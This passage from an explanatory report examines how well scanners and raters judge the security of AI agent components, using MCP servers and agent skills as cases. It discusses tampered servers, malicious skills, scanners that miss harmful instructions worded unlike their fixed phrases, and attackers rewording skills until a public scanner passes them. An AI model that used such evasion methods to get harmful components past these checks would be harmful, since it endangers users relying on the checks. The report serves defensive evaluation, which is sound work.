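Security raters say they have dealt with much of the problem, and Forrester partly agrees. Its analyst Cody Scott told Novinson (2024) that false positives had once led security chiefs to conclude that ratings were "not worth the investment". He thought vendors had since "really stepped up", with better data and more validation of their findings. Bitsight pointed to a new scanning system, and SecurityScorecard to its decision to collect its own data. Forrester's 2024 announcement was more guarded. It called trust "a journey rather than a destination", though it credited vendors with investing in technical accuracy.

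None of these statements includes an error rate. SecurityScorecard quotes Forrester as saying that SecurityScorecard was the only vendor evaluated that published live figures on how often companies refute its findings. Publishing this rate is better than publishing nothing, but it can make the rater look more accurate than it is, because companies that never look at their grade don't refute wrong findings, and the rate doesn't count weaknesses that the rater missed.

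Two years later, Forrester found that raters still rarely used AI agents to test whether companies had resolved the findings against them. In November 2025 a reviewer on PeerSpot (2025), a site for software reviews, complained that clear false positives were still lowering Bitsight ratings. One customer's review shows little more than that such complaints continue.

### MCP scanners against known answers

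Researchers can measure a scanner's errors by running it on systems they have already checked for flaws. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, assembled 130 MCP servers with known flaws in how they handle input and 130 in which two experts had found no such flaws. They compared two existing scanners with their own tool, VIPER-MCP.

MCPSafetyScanner, which uses AI agents to probe a running server, flagged 47 of the vulnerable servers and 56 of the sound ones. Cisco's scanner, with a language model judging the results, flagged 35 vulnerable servers and 32 sound ones. It worked from the descriptions of a server's tools, so it flagged tools that were powerful for legitimate reasons and could not detect flaws in the code.

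VIPER-MCP flagged 120 of the vulnerable servers and none of the sound ones. It searches the code for a path from a tool's input to a risky operation, then has an AI agent use the server to test whether harmful input reaches that operation and has an effect. The agent's model often cleaned up suspicious input before passing it on, so VIPER-MCP had to rephrase its requests. So whether a server's flaw can be exploited depends partly on which model uses the server.

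The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. But even if all ten of its misses were among the other 63, it caught 53 of those, or 84%. The experts also looked only for flaws in input handling, so if a rival scanner flagged a "sound" server for a real fault of another kind, Sun and colleagues would have counted that as a false positive.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's scanner using only its local pattern rules, without a language model. They took real MCP servers, tampered with some of them, and recorded an AI agent using them. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which the tampering had a harmful effect, and 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions.

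In 52 of the 82 tampered versions, the researchers had changed a server's code but not its list of tools. The scanner reads only the list, so it had to give the tampered server and the original the same verdict. In other cases the tampered list contained a harmful instruction, but the wording didn't match the fixed phrases in the scanner's rules.

For a rater of servers, the 16.3% false positive rate overstates the error by an unknown amount. The 1,140 other sessions include some in which a tampered server was present but did no harm, and the rater would want those flagged.

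### Why near-equal rates make a flag worthless

At these rates, the scanner flagged about 116 harmful sessions and 186 others. So 38% of the flagged sessions were harmful, compared with 39% of the sessions it didn't flag, which means that knowing the scanner's verdict didn't help predict whether a session was harmful.

Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that an item is bad. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 servers contain hidden instructions, so the odds that a given server is bad are 1 to 19 before any scan. A scanner with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a factor of 8, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 19, which is the 30% precision given earlier. With the rates King and colleagues measured, the factor is about 1. The scanner would flag 8 bad servers and 155 sound ones, so a flagged server would have a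 5% chance of being bad, the same as a server picked at random.

High recall doesn't help if the false positive rate is just as high. King and colleagues also tested Falco, a widely used program that watches Linux machines for suspicious behaviour. Its standard rules flagged every harmful session, for a recall of 100%, but they also flagged every harmless one. The rules suit an ordinary server, where starting a command line or writing a hidden file is unusual, but the agent in the tests did both as part of its normal work. A rater that borrows rules from conventional security should first run them on harmless agents.

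Scanners for agent skills vary even more. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 91% of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. With its language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), with only high-severity flags counted, the Cisco scanner caught 6.4% of malicious skills and flagged 0.8% of harmless ones. Under that setting, a flag is useful evidence that a skill is malicious, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it is harmless.

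| Test | Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | MCPSafetyScanner | 36% | 43% | 0.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | Cisco MCP scanner with language model | 27% | 25% | 1.1 |
| King and colleagues | Cisco MCP scanner, local pattern rules only | 15.9% | 16.3% | 1.0 |
| King and colleagues | Falco, standard rules | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco skill scanner | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |
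| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco skill scanner with language model | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Cisco skill scanner, high-severity flags only | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8 |

No row gives the scanner's true accuracy, because the result depends on the test items as well as the settings. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), one scanner's recall ranged from 54% to 99% depending on the collection of skills. The labels on the test items can also be wrong. The same study traced 65 apparent misses to six skills that their collections had labelled malicious but in which the researchers found nothing harmful. Several of these papers also introduce a new detector, which does best in the paper's own comparison. A rater choosing a scanner should test it on items that neither the scanner's maker nor a competitor picked.

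Maintainers have noticed the false positives. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that the library's maintainers checked 33 critical findings against it and concluded that none held up. The findings repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access keys and calling their own services, as such skills are supposed to do. The maintainers were judging their own product, but they published their reasoning so that others can check it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a scanner that similarly mistook sample commands in documentation and fake passwords in test files for real dangers, and puts its precision at 1.1% at most.

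### A checking procedure

A rater of AI components should start by attaching a label to every finding. For the furniture maker's catalogue server, the labels might work like this:

| Label | What the rater knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It has seen a sign | The server lists an image library with a known flaw |
| Confirmed | The weakness exists in the version it graded | The library's code contains the flaw and no backported fix |
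| Exploitable | A test caused harm in a stated set-up | An agent with a named model triggered the flaw on a copy of the server |
| Ruled out | The weakness is absent or out of reach | The server never uses the faulty part of the library |
| Could not check | It tried and couldn't tell | Part of the code is private |

On this scale, Black Kite's 963 companies would stay at "possible", with a note that HTTP/2 is on, and the 880 would move to "could not check". The rater should include the label wherever it reports the finding, including in press releases, and should write that a server "has" a weakness only after confirming it.

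The rater also needs to measure its own errors by hand. Kraishan did this for the scanner used in the census of the MCP registry, checking 42 flagged findings from each class and 120 files without any flags. Kraishan judged each case by written rules and counted anything undecidable as a false positive. Overall precision was 56%, but it varied widely between classes. It was 79% to 93% for problems that a scanner can recognise from a fixed pattern, such as a dependency with no limit on its version. For problems that depend on what the program later does with a value, it was only 17% to 24%. A rater with these results could publish findings of the first kind as they come in, and have a person check every finding of the second kind before it affects a grade.

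A rater can't estimate recall without checking unflagged items, which is tedious. In *After the Party* (2026), a study of three skill scanners, about 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, after weighting. The sample has to be large because bad items are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 of 20,000 servers, and hand checks suggest that 600 of those flags are right. The rater then checks 200 of the 19,000 unflagged servers and finds two bad ones. The rater's best estimate is that the scanner missed 190 bad servers, which gives a recall of 76%. Because this estimate rests on only two bad servers, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 96%.

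Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged items mixed together, without the scanner's verdict, and two people should judge each item separately. Otherwise they will tend to agree with the scanner.

Some developers deliberately accept false positives. The scanner in *SkillAudit* (2026) found 90.9% of 186 planted problems but also over-reported, which its developers accepted because they considered a missed flaw worse than a false warning. This makes sense for someone checking their own code before release. But a rater's warnings are about other people's work, so a rater should use such a scanner only to decide what to check by hand.

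The rater should publish precision and estimated recall for each class of finding, along with the sample sizes and the scanner's version and settings. If it hasn't measured precision or recall yet, it should say so, as Padilla does about the scan of internet-facing MCP servers. It should repeat the hand checks whenever it changes the scanner's rules or the language model behind them, since either change can make the old error rates wrong.

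## Measuring whether raters agree

Few buyers can check a rater's findings by hand, but many can look up the same company or skill with a second rater. If the two raters disagree, one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

### Four scores for one university

Keskin and colleagues invited ten firms to score their employer, the University at Albany. Four did, and the others wanted a fee first.

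| Rater | Score | Share of maximum | Rater's interpretation | With a 65% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 482 of 850 | 57% | High risk | Reject |
| Bitsight | 540 to 570 of 900 | 60–63% | Bottom 30% of the education sector | Reject |
| RiskRecon | 6.8 of 10 | 68% | Bottom 20% of the education sector | Accept |
| ComplyScore | 80 of 100 | 80% | B | Accept |

A buyer who required 65% of the maximum would reject the university on two scores and accept it on the other two.

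Part of this conflict comes from the arithmetic. Dividing each score by its scale's maximum assumes that every scale starts at zero, but Bitsight's starts at 250 and RiskRecon's at 1. Measured from the bottom of each scale, Bitsight's score is 45% to 49% and RiskRecon's is 64%, so three of the four scores fall below the cut-off. This fits the raters' own interpretations, since all but ComplyScore judged the university weak. ComplyScore's 80 was only an initial score, and the firm, which focuses on management and compliance, normally adds a questionnaire before it gives a final score.

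A buyer therefore shouldn't apply one percentage cut-off to several raters' scales. An organisation's rank among similar organisations is easier to compare across raters, and in this case Bitsight's and RiskRecon's rankings are consistent.

The detailed findings are harder to reconcile. Bitsight reported that spam and infections with remotely controlled malware were highly likely. RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10 for signs of current compromise, and ComplyScore gave it 100 out of 100 on a measure that implied no infections in the past year. Bitsight may have detected infected machines that the others missed, or counted machines that the others didn't attribute to the university.

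One university is too small a sample to show how often raters disagree, and Keskin and colleagues call for a larger one. They want security ratings to become as consistent as American credit scores, which usually differ little between bureaus. But raters that share data and a formula will also share mistakes, so consistency alone doesn't make a grade accurate.

### Cohen's kappa

When raters give yes-or-no verdicts, the obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which they give the same answer. That share can be high by chance. Suppose two scanners check the same 1,000 skills:

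| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| A doesn't flag | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The scanners agree on 600 skills, or 60%. But if each had flagged as many skills as it actually did, chosen at random, both would have flagged about 32 (40% of 80) and both would have passed about 552 (60% of 920). They would still have agreed on about 58.4%.

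Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.600 − 0.584) ÷ (1 − 0.584), or about 0.04. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree only as often as they would by chance.

Kappa can be low simply because one scanner flags far more skills than the other. Scanner A flags 400 skills and B only 80, so they must disagree on at least 320. Even if A had flagged every skill that B did, kappa would be only 0.23. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore publish the flag rates too.

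### Three studies of skill scanners

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, the latest public versions in the ClawHub registry at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal scans a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyser searches the code and text for risky patterns. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, assesses what a skill's instructions and declared capabilities could lead an agent to do. VirusTotal flagged 8% of the skills, the static analyser 7% and SkillSpector 49%.

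| Pair | Kappa | Highest kappa possible at these flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analyser | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static analyser and SkillSpector | 0.082 | 0.14 |

Koc and colleagues call all three values slight, but the last column, calculated from their flag rates, shows that they don't mean the same thing. VirusTotal and the static analyser flag similar numbers of skills, so they could have agreed almost completely, yet they had only 586 flagged skills in common. SkillSpector flags so many skills that its kappa with either of the others was bound to be low. It flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so those two agree more than their kappa suggests.

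*After the Party* studied the same registry three weeks later, using VirusTotal, a static analyser and a scanner based on a language model. It also had people judge a sample of the skills, a step Koc and colleagues left for later work.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Three scanners came from the outside security firms that check skills for the site, one came from Cisco, and the researchers built the fifth from a GPT-5.3 model. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 72% were flagged by only one.

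| Study | Scanners | Skills | Flagged by at least one | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 3 | 67,453 | 35,600 | 468 |
| *After the Party* | 3 | 61,990 | 24,148 | 446 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 5 | 27,111 | 8,402 | 33 |

In all three studies, fewer than 2% of the skills flagged by at least one scanner were flagged by all of them. A registry would warn users about a very different set of skills depending on which scanner it chose.

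### Different targets and thresholds

In some of these disagreements, both raters can be right. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses the login from a user's desktop app to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry's final verdict was "clean". The skill openly does what it promises, which supports the verdict, but the user still hands over access to private meetings, which supports the risk score.

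VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry finally classed as malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the 25,504 skills classed as merely suspicious, and SkillSpector flagged 75%. This suggests that VirusTotal mostly finds malware and SkillSpector mostly finds skills with too much power or too little disclosure. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the registry's verdict came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues work for NVIDIA and for the foundation behind the registry, so they have some interest in presenting the scanners as complementary.

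Even researchers can judge different things when they assign labels. *MaliciousSkillBench* found 34 skills with conflicting labels in the datasets it combined. In one case, four records contained an identical spreadsheet skill, but two were labelled harmless and two malicious. The labels may have described the test around the skill rather than the skill itself.

Raters can also disagree because they have different information. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the severity scores given by 288 organisations that register software flaws with those in the US national database. Everyone used the same scoring system, but by one measure, 73% of the organisations differed from the database on at least one part of the score for most of the flaws they rated. The most common causes included thin descriptions of the flaws and facts that only one scorer knew.

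Two raters could also run the same program on the same skill and publish opposite verdicts because they set different thresholds. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, SkillSpector ran without its language model. When only its "block" verdicts counted as flags, it caught 3.3% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. Counting "caution" verdicts too raised these figures to 15.1% and 4.2%. Changing the language model a scanner uses can have a similar effect. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) ran one skill scanner with several models and found that the false positive rate in particular varied between them.

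Holzbauer and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. Koc and colleagues report 8% at the end of May. VirusTotal's criteria or the mix of skills in the growing registry may have changed, or the two teams may have interpreted the same statuses differently. Any comparison between raters should record the scanner's version, the date and the rule for what counts as a flag.

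### How repository context changes verdicts

Holzbauer and colleagues also tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when viewed with the rest of the software project they came from. For example, a skill that reads passwords may look dangerous on its own but ordinary inside a password manager. The researchers sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 scanner had rated high risk, and had 2,887 left after some downloads failed. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of the project's code files.

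Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners that ignore the surrounding project greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it on every skill.

The direction of this result is believable, but 0.52% is probably too low an estimate of the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The 15 skills fitted their projects, and the projects themselves looked suspicious. An attacker could pass this check by putting a harmful skill in a project with a harmless description, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, the true share of malicious projects could still be around 15%.

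The study gives raters reason not to treat two flags as confirmation. All 2,887 cases had two flags, and most appear to have been false alarms.

### When a second flag is useful

A second flag adds information only if the two scanners tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier invented example, one flag raises the chance that a server is bad from 5% to 30%. A flag from a second scanner with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes would raise it to 77%. If the second scanner always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 30%.

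Agreement did help to identify false alarms in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026). The study used two methods to flag skills. In one, a language model read the whole skill, and in the other it read only the passages that had received the most attention from a smaller model. Reviewers found 27 clear false alarms, only 3 of which were among the 133 skills that both methods had flagged. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used language models to look for rule violations in records of AI agents taking tests. The models' verdicts matched those of human graders more often when the models agreed with each other.

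Two scanners can agree because they make the same mistake. If both treat access to passwords as suspicious, both will wrongly flag a password manager's skill. Before a rater counts two verdicts as separate evidence, it should check on labelled items how often the scanners are wrong about the same item.

### What each combining rule costs

*After the Party* lets us compare rules for combining verdicts. Two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences by discussion. They asked whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, a much lower bar than proof of malice. The study weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills. By its published rates, about 107 of these raised a real concern and 169 didn't.

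| Rule | Real concerns caught, of 107 | False alarms, of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any scanner does | 70 (65%) | 52 (31%) |
| Language-model scanner alone | 65 (61%) | 32 (19%) |
| Flag if at least two scanners do | At most 46 (43%) | At most 13 (8%) |
| VirusTotal alone | 27 (25%) | 26 (15%) |
| Static analyser alone | 23 (22%) | 8 (5%) |

The rows for the two combined rules are calculated from the study's figures, which give only an upper limit for the majority rule. All the rates are uncertain. For example, the language-model scanner's recall could plausibly be between 53% and 70%. The pool includes only skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version, so it doesn't represent the whole registry.

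The any-flag rule is hard to justify with these scanners. It catches four or five more real concerns than the language-model scanner alone, but adds about 20 false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if missing a concern is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. But concerns are unusually common in this pool. If the same rates held among 1,000 skills of which 50 were bad, the rule would catch about two more bad skills and add about 116 false alarms.

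The any-flag rule also penalises publishers with many skills, because one flagged skill is enough to mark a publisher down. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19% of the skills on skills.sh had been flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of the code repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with widely installed skills, the figure was 61%.

A majority rule keeps false alarms low but would miss more than half of the real concerns in this pool. It works worst when scanners are designed to detect different things, because a majority will never flag malware that only an antivirus engine can detect.

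### The limits of human review

A rater can instead send conflicting verdicts to a person. The scanner in *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) does this as its last step. A pattern check that takes little compute clears most skills, a language model examines the rest, and models from three developers then vote on those that still look risky. If they disagree, each model reads the others' evidence and votes again. SkillSieve accepts a two-to-one vote for "malicious", but sends a two-to-one vote for "safe" to a person.

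Of 390 skills, 55 of them malicious, this procedure sent only four to human review. One of the four was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have cleared it. SkillSieve caught 52 of the 55 malicious skills, with five false alarms, if the four sent to review count as flagged. The three it missed all received unanimous "safe" votes, so no rule based on disagreement would have sent them to a person.

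SkillSieve did less well on other researchers' test items. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), which introduces a competing scanner, ran five scanners on the same 556 cases and found that SkillSieve had substantially lower recall than the competing scanner. The early pattern check is a risk in any such design because the skills it clears are never passed to later steps.

Human reviewers also disagree. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, two reviewers read 359 flagged skills in full, and 121 remained disputed. The reported precision of 83% excludes these. Precision would be 47% if all the disputed skills were harmless and 90% if all were malicious. These figures leave out 80 skills that the reviewers classed as security-testing tools. A rater that relies on human review should report how many cases its reviewers couldn't settle and calculate precision both ways.

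*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which scores AI models on whether they give in to harmful requests, had people recheck the 84 answers on which its automated grader and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers didn't know either verdict, and they changed 18 of the 84 human labels. This is good practice, but it can only make the automated grader look better, since every changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement. Reviewers should also get a random sample of the answers on which the grader and the first reviewer agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

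### Reporting several verdicts

Verdicts on different questions should usually stay separate. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reached this conclusion about systems that rank software flaws. One system measures how severe a flaw is, another predicts whether attackers will use it soon, and a third recommends what to do about it. According to the study, simply combining the scores may amplify noise.

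For the furniture maker's quote-comparing skill, a rater could publish one result for known malware, one for risky code and one for the access the skill requires. The furniture maker would have to read three results and couldn't set a single pass mark. But it could reject the skill if it's flagged for malware, and accept broad access to files if the agent runs on a computer with nothing private on it.

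Combining results makes sense when several scanners address the same question. The rater should first run them all on the same labelled items. *Securing the AI Agent* introduced SkillTrustBench, which has 5,520 labelled cases, though the benchmark's creators also make a scanner. The rater can then work out how many bad items each combining rule misses and how many harmless ones it flags, and choose a rule that suits its users.

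The right rule also depends on how many items someone has to check. The furniture maker installs a handful of skills on an agent that can spend money, so it can have an employee look into every flag. If scanners flagged a third of the skills on a site with 60,000, the site would have 20,000 to review. It could immediately hold back skills flagged as malware and have people review conflicting verdicts, starting with the most widely installed skills.

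Whatever rule it uses to combine verdicts, the rater should show each scanner's verdict next to the combined one. "One of three scanners flagged this skill, for broad file access" is more useful to the furniture maker than "suspicious", and the skill's developer can see from it what to fix or dispute.

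## Combining findings into a grade and disclosing the method

To turn its checked findings into a grade, a rater must decide how much each kind of finding counts, whether some findings override the rest, whether to compare the rated party with its peers, and what to do when evidence is missing. Two raters with identical findings can publish different grades if they make these choices differently.

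### Weights and peer comparison

SecurityScorecard shows each company ten scores for different areas of security, but Sohval explains that only the weights of individual types of issue determine the total. These weights reflect how strongly each type is associated with breaches.

How much the total rises also depends on the proportion of findings a company fixes. In an example from SecurityScorecard's *How Does Scoring Work* (2025), a company has 200 findings of one type. Fixing 20 of them raises the score by as many points as then fixing 18 of the remaining 180, because each step removes 10%. The score therefore falls with the logarithm of the number of findings, and going from 200 to 100 raises it as much as going from 2 to 1. A company with thousands of findings can fix many of them and see little change in its score.

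In an older version of its method, SecurityScorecard compared companies with others of similar size and industry. Such comparisons work less well for agent components, because the best server in a registry would get an A even if every server there were dangerous. A rater of agents should grade against fixed criteria and show rank among peers separately.

### RiskRubric

The Cloud Security Alliance launched RiskRubric in 2025 with more than 40 AI models, which it planned to retest every month. According to Sima, the raters gave each model over 1,000 prompts to measure how much its answers varied, in addition to the hostile prompts. They also reviewed each model's documentation.

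The test results feed into indicators, and *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes three of them. One measures whether crafted inputs can make a model ignore its restrictions or reveal its system prompt, another compares the model's answers with trusted references, and the third checks for leaks of personal data. The indicators are combined into six "pillars", and a weighted average of the pillars gives a score out of 100 and a letter grade.

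In June 2026 Catteddu announced new weights:

| Pillar | New weight (2026) | Old weight (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 20% | 25% |
| Privacy | 16% | 20% |
| Reliability | 16% | 20% |
| Safety | 16% | 15% |
| Transparency | 16% | 15% |
| Excessive Agency | 16% | none |
| Reputation | none | 5% |

Reputation was dropped because it mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. Excessive Agency measures whether a system stays within its assigned limits, which matters more now that the scheme is expanding to MCP servers and agents. Server tests cover how well the tools resist abuse and whether the software they depend on is safe, while agent tests cover whole tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on the impact and likelihood of attacks and on how often test attacks succeed.

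A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. With the 2026 weights, an agent that scores 90 on five pillars and 30 on Excessive Agency gets about 80 overall. The furniture maker might accept that agent without noticing that it often exceeds its spending limit. The new version adjusts the weights to the type of system, which could reduce this problem but can't remove it.

The new version also lets several organisations run their own scanners, and a "confidence index" rises with the number that contributed to a score. The index will overstate confidence if the scanners tend to make the same mistakes. The requirements for scanner operators are more useful. Operators must keep the raw test results for audit, state which version of the method they used, disclose when they are grading their own products, and get stable scores when they repeat a test.

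### SpiderRating

SpiderRating, built by a small team, grades MCP servers and skills whose code is public. It gives each server a score out of 10 for its tool descriptions, for security and for "metadata", which includes its licence, maintenance and popularity.

In SpiderRating's *Methodology*, the security score starts at 10 and loses 3 points for each critical finding, 2 for each high, 1 for each medium and 0.25 for each low. Tests and good error handling can add back up to 2 points. The formula does not adjust for server size, so five high-severity findings can bring the score to zero whether a server has five tools or 1,000. This is harsh on large servers but defensible, since an agent that connects to a server is exposed to all of its flaws.

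SpiderRating also uses caps, which limit the grade regardless of the average score. Any critical finding means an F, a security score below 5 means a C at best, and a missing source repository means a D at best. Caps prevent good documentation from making up for a backdoor, but a server that narrowly avoids a cap can still get a good grade. For example, a server with two high-severity findings and one medium one has a security score of exactly 5, so the cap doesn't apply. With perfect scores for descriptions and metadata, it would get 8.3 overall, a B.

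Caps also make scanner errors more serious, because a single false finding can fail a server. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones* reviewed the code of six popular servers among the 114 with an F, and concluded that three of them didn't deserve it. In TrendRadar, which had 49,000 GitHub stars, the scanner had mistaken a standard, safe database query for a flaw. It had flagged another server 19 times for other safe queries. All three servers rose to a C.

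The team then corrected the two faulty rules and rescanned the F-grade servers, which changed 16 grades. It reported a 14% false positive rate and called the other F grades confirmed. But the rescan could only reveal errors that those two corrections fixed. The hand check found three wrong grades out of six, and with so few servers, the true share of wrong grades could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

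SpiderRating's *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down* is more informative because it reports the precision of individual rules, based on 10,970 findings checked by hand. Precision was 76% for flaws that let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder, 32% for flaws that let an attacker run commands, and 2.7% for passwords and keys left in the code. Precision was lower on security tools, because their code contains examples of the attacks they detect. For example, 145 of the 146 findings in the code of Cisco's MCP scanner were false.

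The team called three of its rules "essentially broken" and labelled their findings as low-confidence. One of these, the rule for passwords and keys, was wrong 97% of the time. Yet SpiderRating's *Scoring & Grades* lists passwords and keys left in the code among the flaws that force an F. A rater should cap a grade only after confirming the finding, even if some bad servers keep a better grade for a few days.

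### How new weights change a letter

Suppose the furniture maker's catalogue server has the average scores in SpiderRating's *We Rated 5,928 MCP Servers. Zero Scored an A*: 3.13 for descriptions, 6.21 for security and 5.89 for metadata. It has no critical findings and its code is public, so no cap applies. An earlier version of SpiderRating's *Methodology* weighted the three parts at 35%, 35% and 30%, which gives the server 5.04. The current weights for servers are 38%, 34% and 28%, which give it 4.95. A C starts at 5.0 in both versions, so the server loses its C only because the weights changed.

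| | Descriptions | Security | Metadata | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights | 3.13 × 0.35 = 1.10 | 6.21 × 0.35 = 2.17 | 5.89 × 0.30 = 1.77 | 5.04 | C |
| Later weights | 3.13 × 0.38 = 1.19 | 6.21 × 0.34 = 2.11 | 5.89 × 0.28 = 1.65 | 4.95 | D |

The server's grade drops by one letter even though the volunteer who maintains it hasn't changed the code. If the furniture maker requires at least a C, it has to disconnect the server over a difference of 0.09 points, which is far smaller than the scanner's errors.

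Grade cut-offs have a similar effect. When SpiderRating launched, an A started at 8.0, but it now starts at 9.0. The best servers score between 8.5 and 8.9, so the headline that no server earned an A holds only under the newer cut-off.

Other raters of MCP servers use very different weights. PointGuard AI gives security half the weight. In Arcade's *How We Score Every MCP Server*, the formula for servers with public code has no separate security component, and half the grade depends on how well the tools are defined. PointGuard AI gave a D or an F to 67% of the servers it rated, while SpiderRating gave those grades to 22%. The two raters tested different collections with different scanners, so the weights explain only part of this gap, but buyers can't treat the two raters' letter grades as equivalent.

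A rater should publish the numeric score next to the letter grade and mark grades that fall close to a cut-off. Before adopting a set of weights, it should recalculate all its grades with each weight a few percentage points higher or lower. If many grades change, the scale has more levels than the evidence supports.

### Missing evidence

The furniture maker's payment server is hosted and its code is private, so SpiderRating would give it a D at best. Arcade has a separate formula for hosted servers, which gives 40% of the weight to following the protocol, 30% to security checks and 30% to support, so the same server could get an A+. The D penalises the firm for keeping its code private, and the A+ could lead readers to think the server was checked more thoroughly than an outsider can check it.

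A rater that lacks one score faces the same choice. If the average server above had no security score, counting the missing score as zero would give 2.84, an F, while spreading its weight over the other two parts would give 4.30, a D. Bitsight fills some gaps with default grades. *Ratings Algorithm Update (RAU26)* (Conry, 2026) lists a change to the default email grades for organisations with no domains. Those organisations' ratings can change even though Bitsight has observed nothing new about them.

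In *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of evidence affects predictions of a score. They used 5,188 distinct email configurations from a commercial rating platform, each with a score out of 100 and results from up to 40 checks. Some checks examine the settings of a particular protection, so they apply only to organisations that use it.

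The researchers trained a model to predict the platform's scores. It was off by 0.78 points on average when its inputs included which checks applied, and by 1.46 when it was given only the results. Low scores were harder to predict and tended to belong to organisations with fewer applicable checks.

Hanad and colleagues then withheld some of the checks from the model. With the 22 most widely applicable checks left, 2.3% of its predictions changed by more than two points. That share rose to 69% with 18 checks and 97% with 10. With 10 checks, the predicted score also rose by 20 points on average.

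This instability is in the researchers' model, not the platform's formula, so raters shouldn't adopt 22 checks as a minimum. But they can test their own formulas the same way, by hiding some results and measuring how far the grades move. They should also publish how many checks applied to each rated party, and withhold the letter grade when too few applied for it to be stable.

### The case for secrecy

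Hanad and colleagues built their model because rating platforms don't want to reveal exactly how much each repair would raise a score. A company that could ask about many hypothetical repairs might work out the formula, and a competitor could then copy it. The model lets the platform give an approximate answer instead.

This protection has a drawback for companies that want to improve, because they might skip a useful repair if they trust a wrong prediction of its effect. The researchers tested a model's predictions for 51 configurations to which an organisation could add DMARC, which guards against forged email. The predicted gain averaged 9.7 points, and the average error was 8.2 points. In three of the four cases they describe in detail, the reference gain was 25 points but the model predicted a small loss. A second model correctly marked those three predictions as unreliable, but the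 average error among the predictions it accepted was still 6.9 points.

Secrecy may not protect the scoring method very well either. The model came within a point of the platform's scores after training on about 4,000 configurations, so anyone with a similar archive of check results and scores could probably copy the method closely.

Gaming is a better reason for secrecy. SpiderRating offers a command that rewrites a server's tool descriptions, and reports that it raises the average description score from 3.1 to at least 7.5. That would lift the catalogue server from 4.95 to about 6.6, comfortably a C, without fixing any security flaws. Clearer descriptions help an agent choose the right tool, so this isn't pure gaming. But SpiderRating warns that a malicious tool can attract agents with a better-sounding description. Hiding the weight wouldn't solve this, but the rater could report description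 quality separately so that it can't offset poor security.

The argument is stronger for the detection rules. Someone who writes a malicious skill can run SpiderRating's public scanner on it repeatedly and change the wording until it passes. Publishing the details of a flaw can also help attackers use it before the maintainer fixes it.

### The case for disclosure

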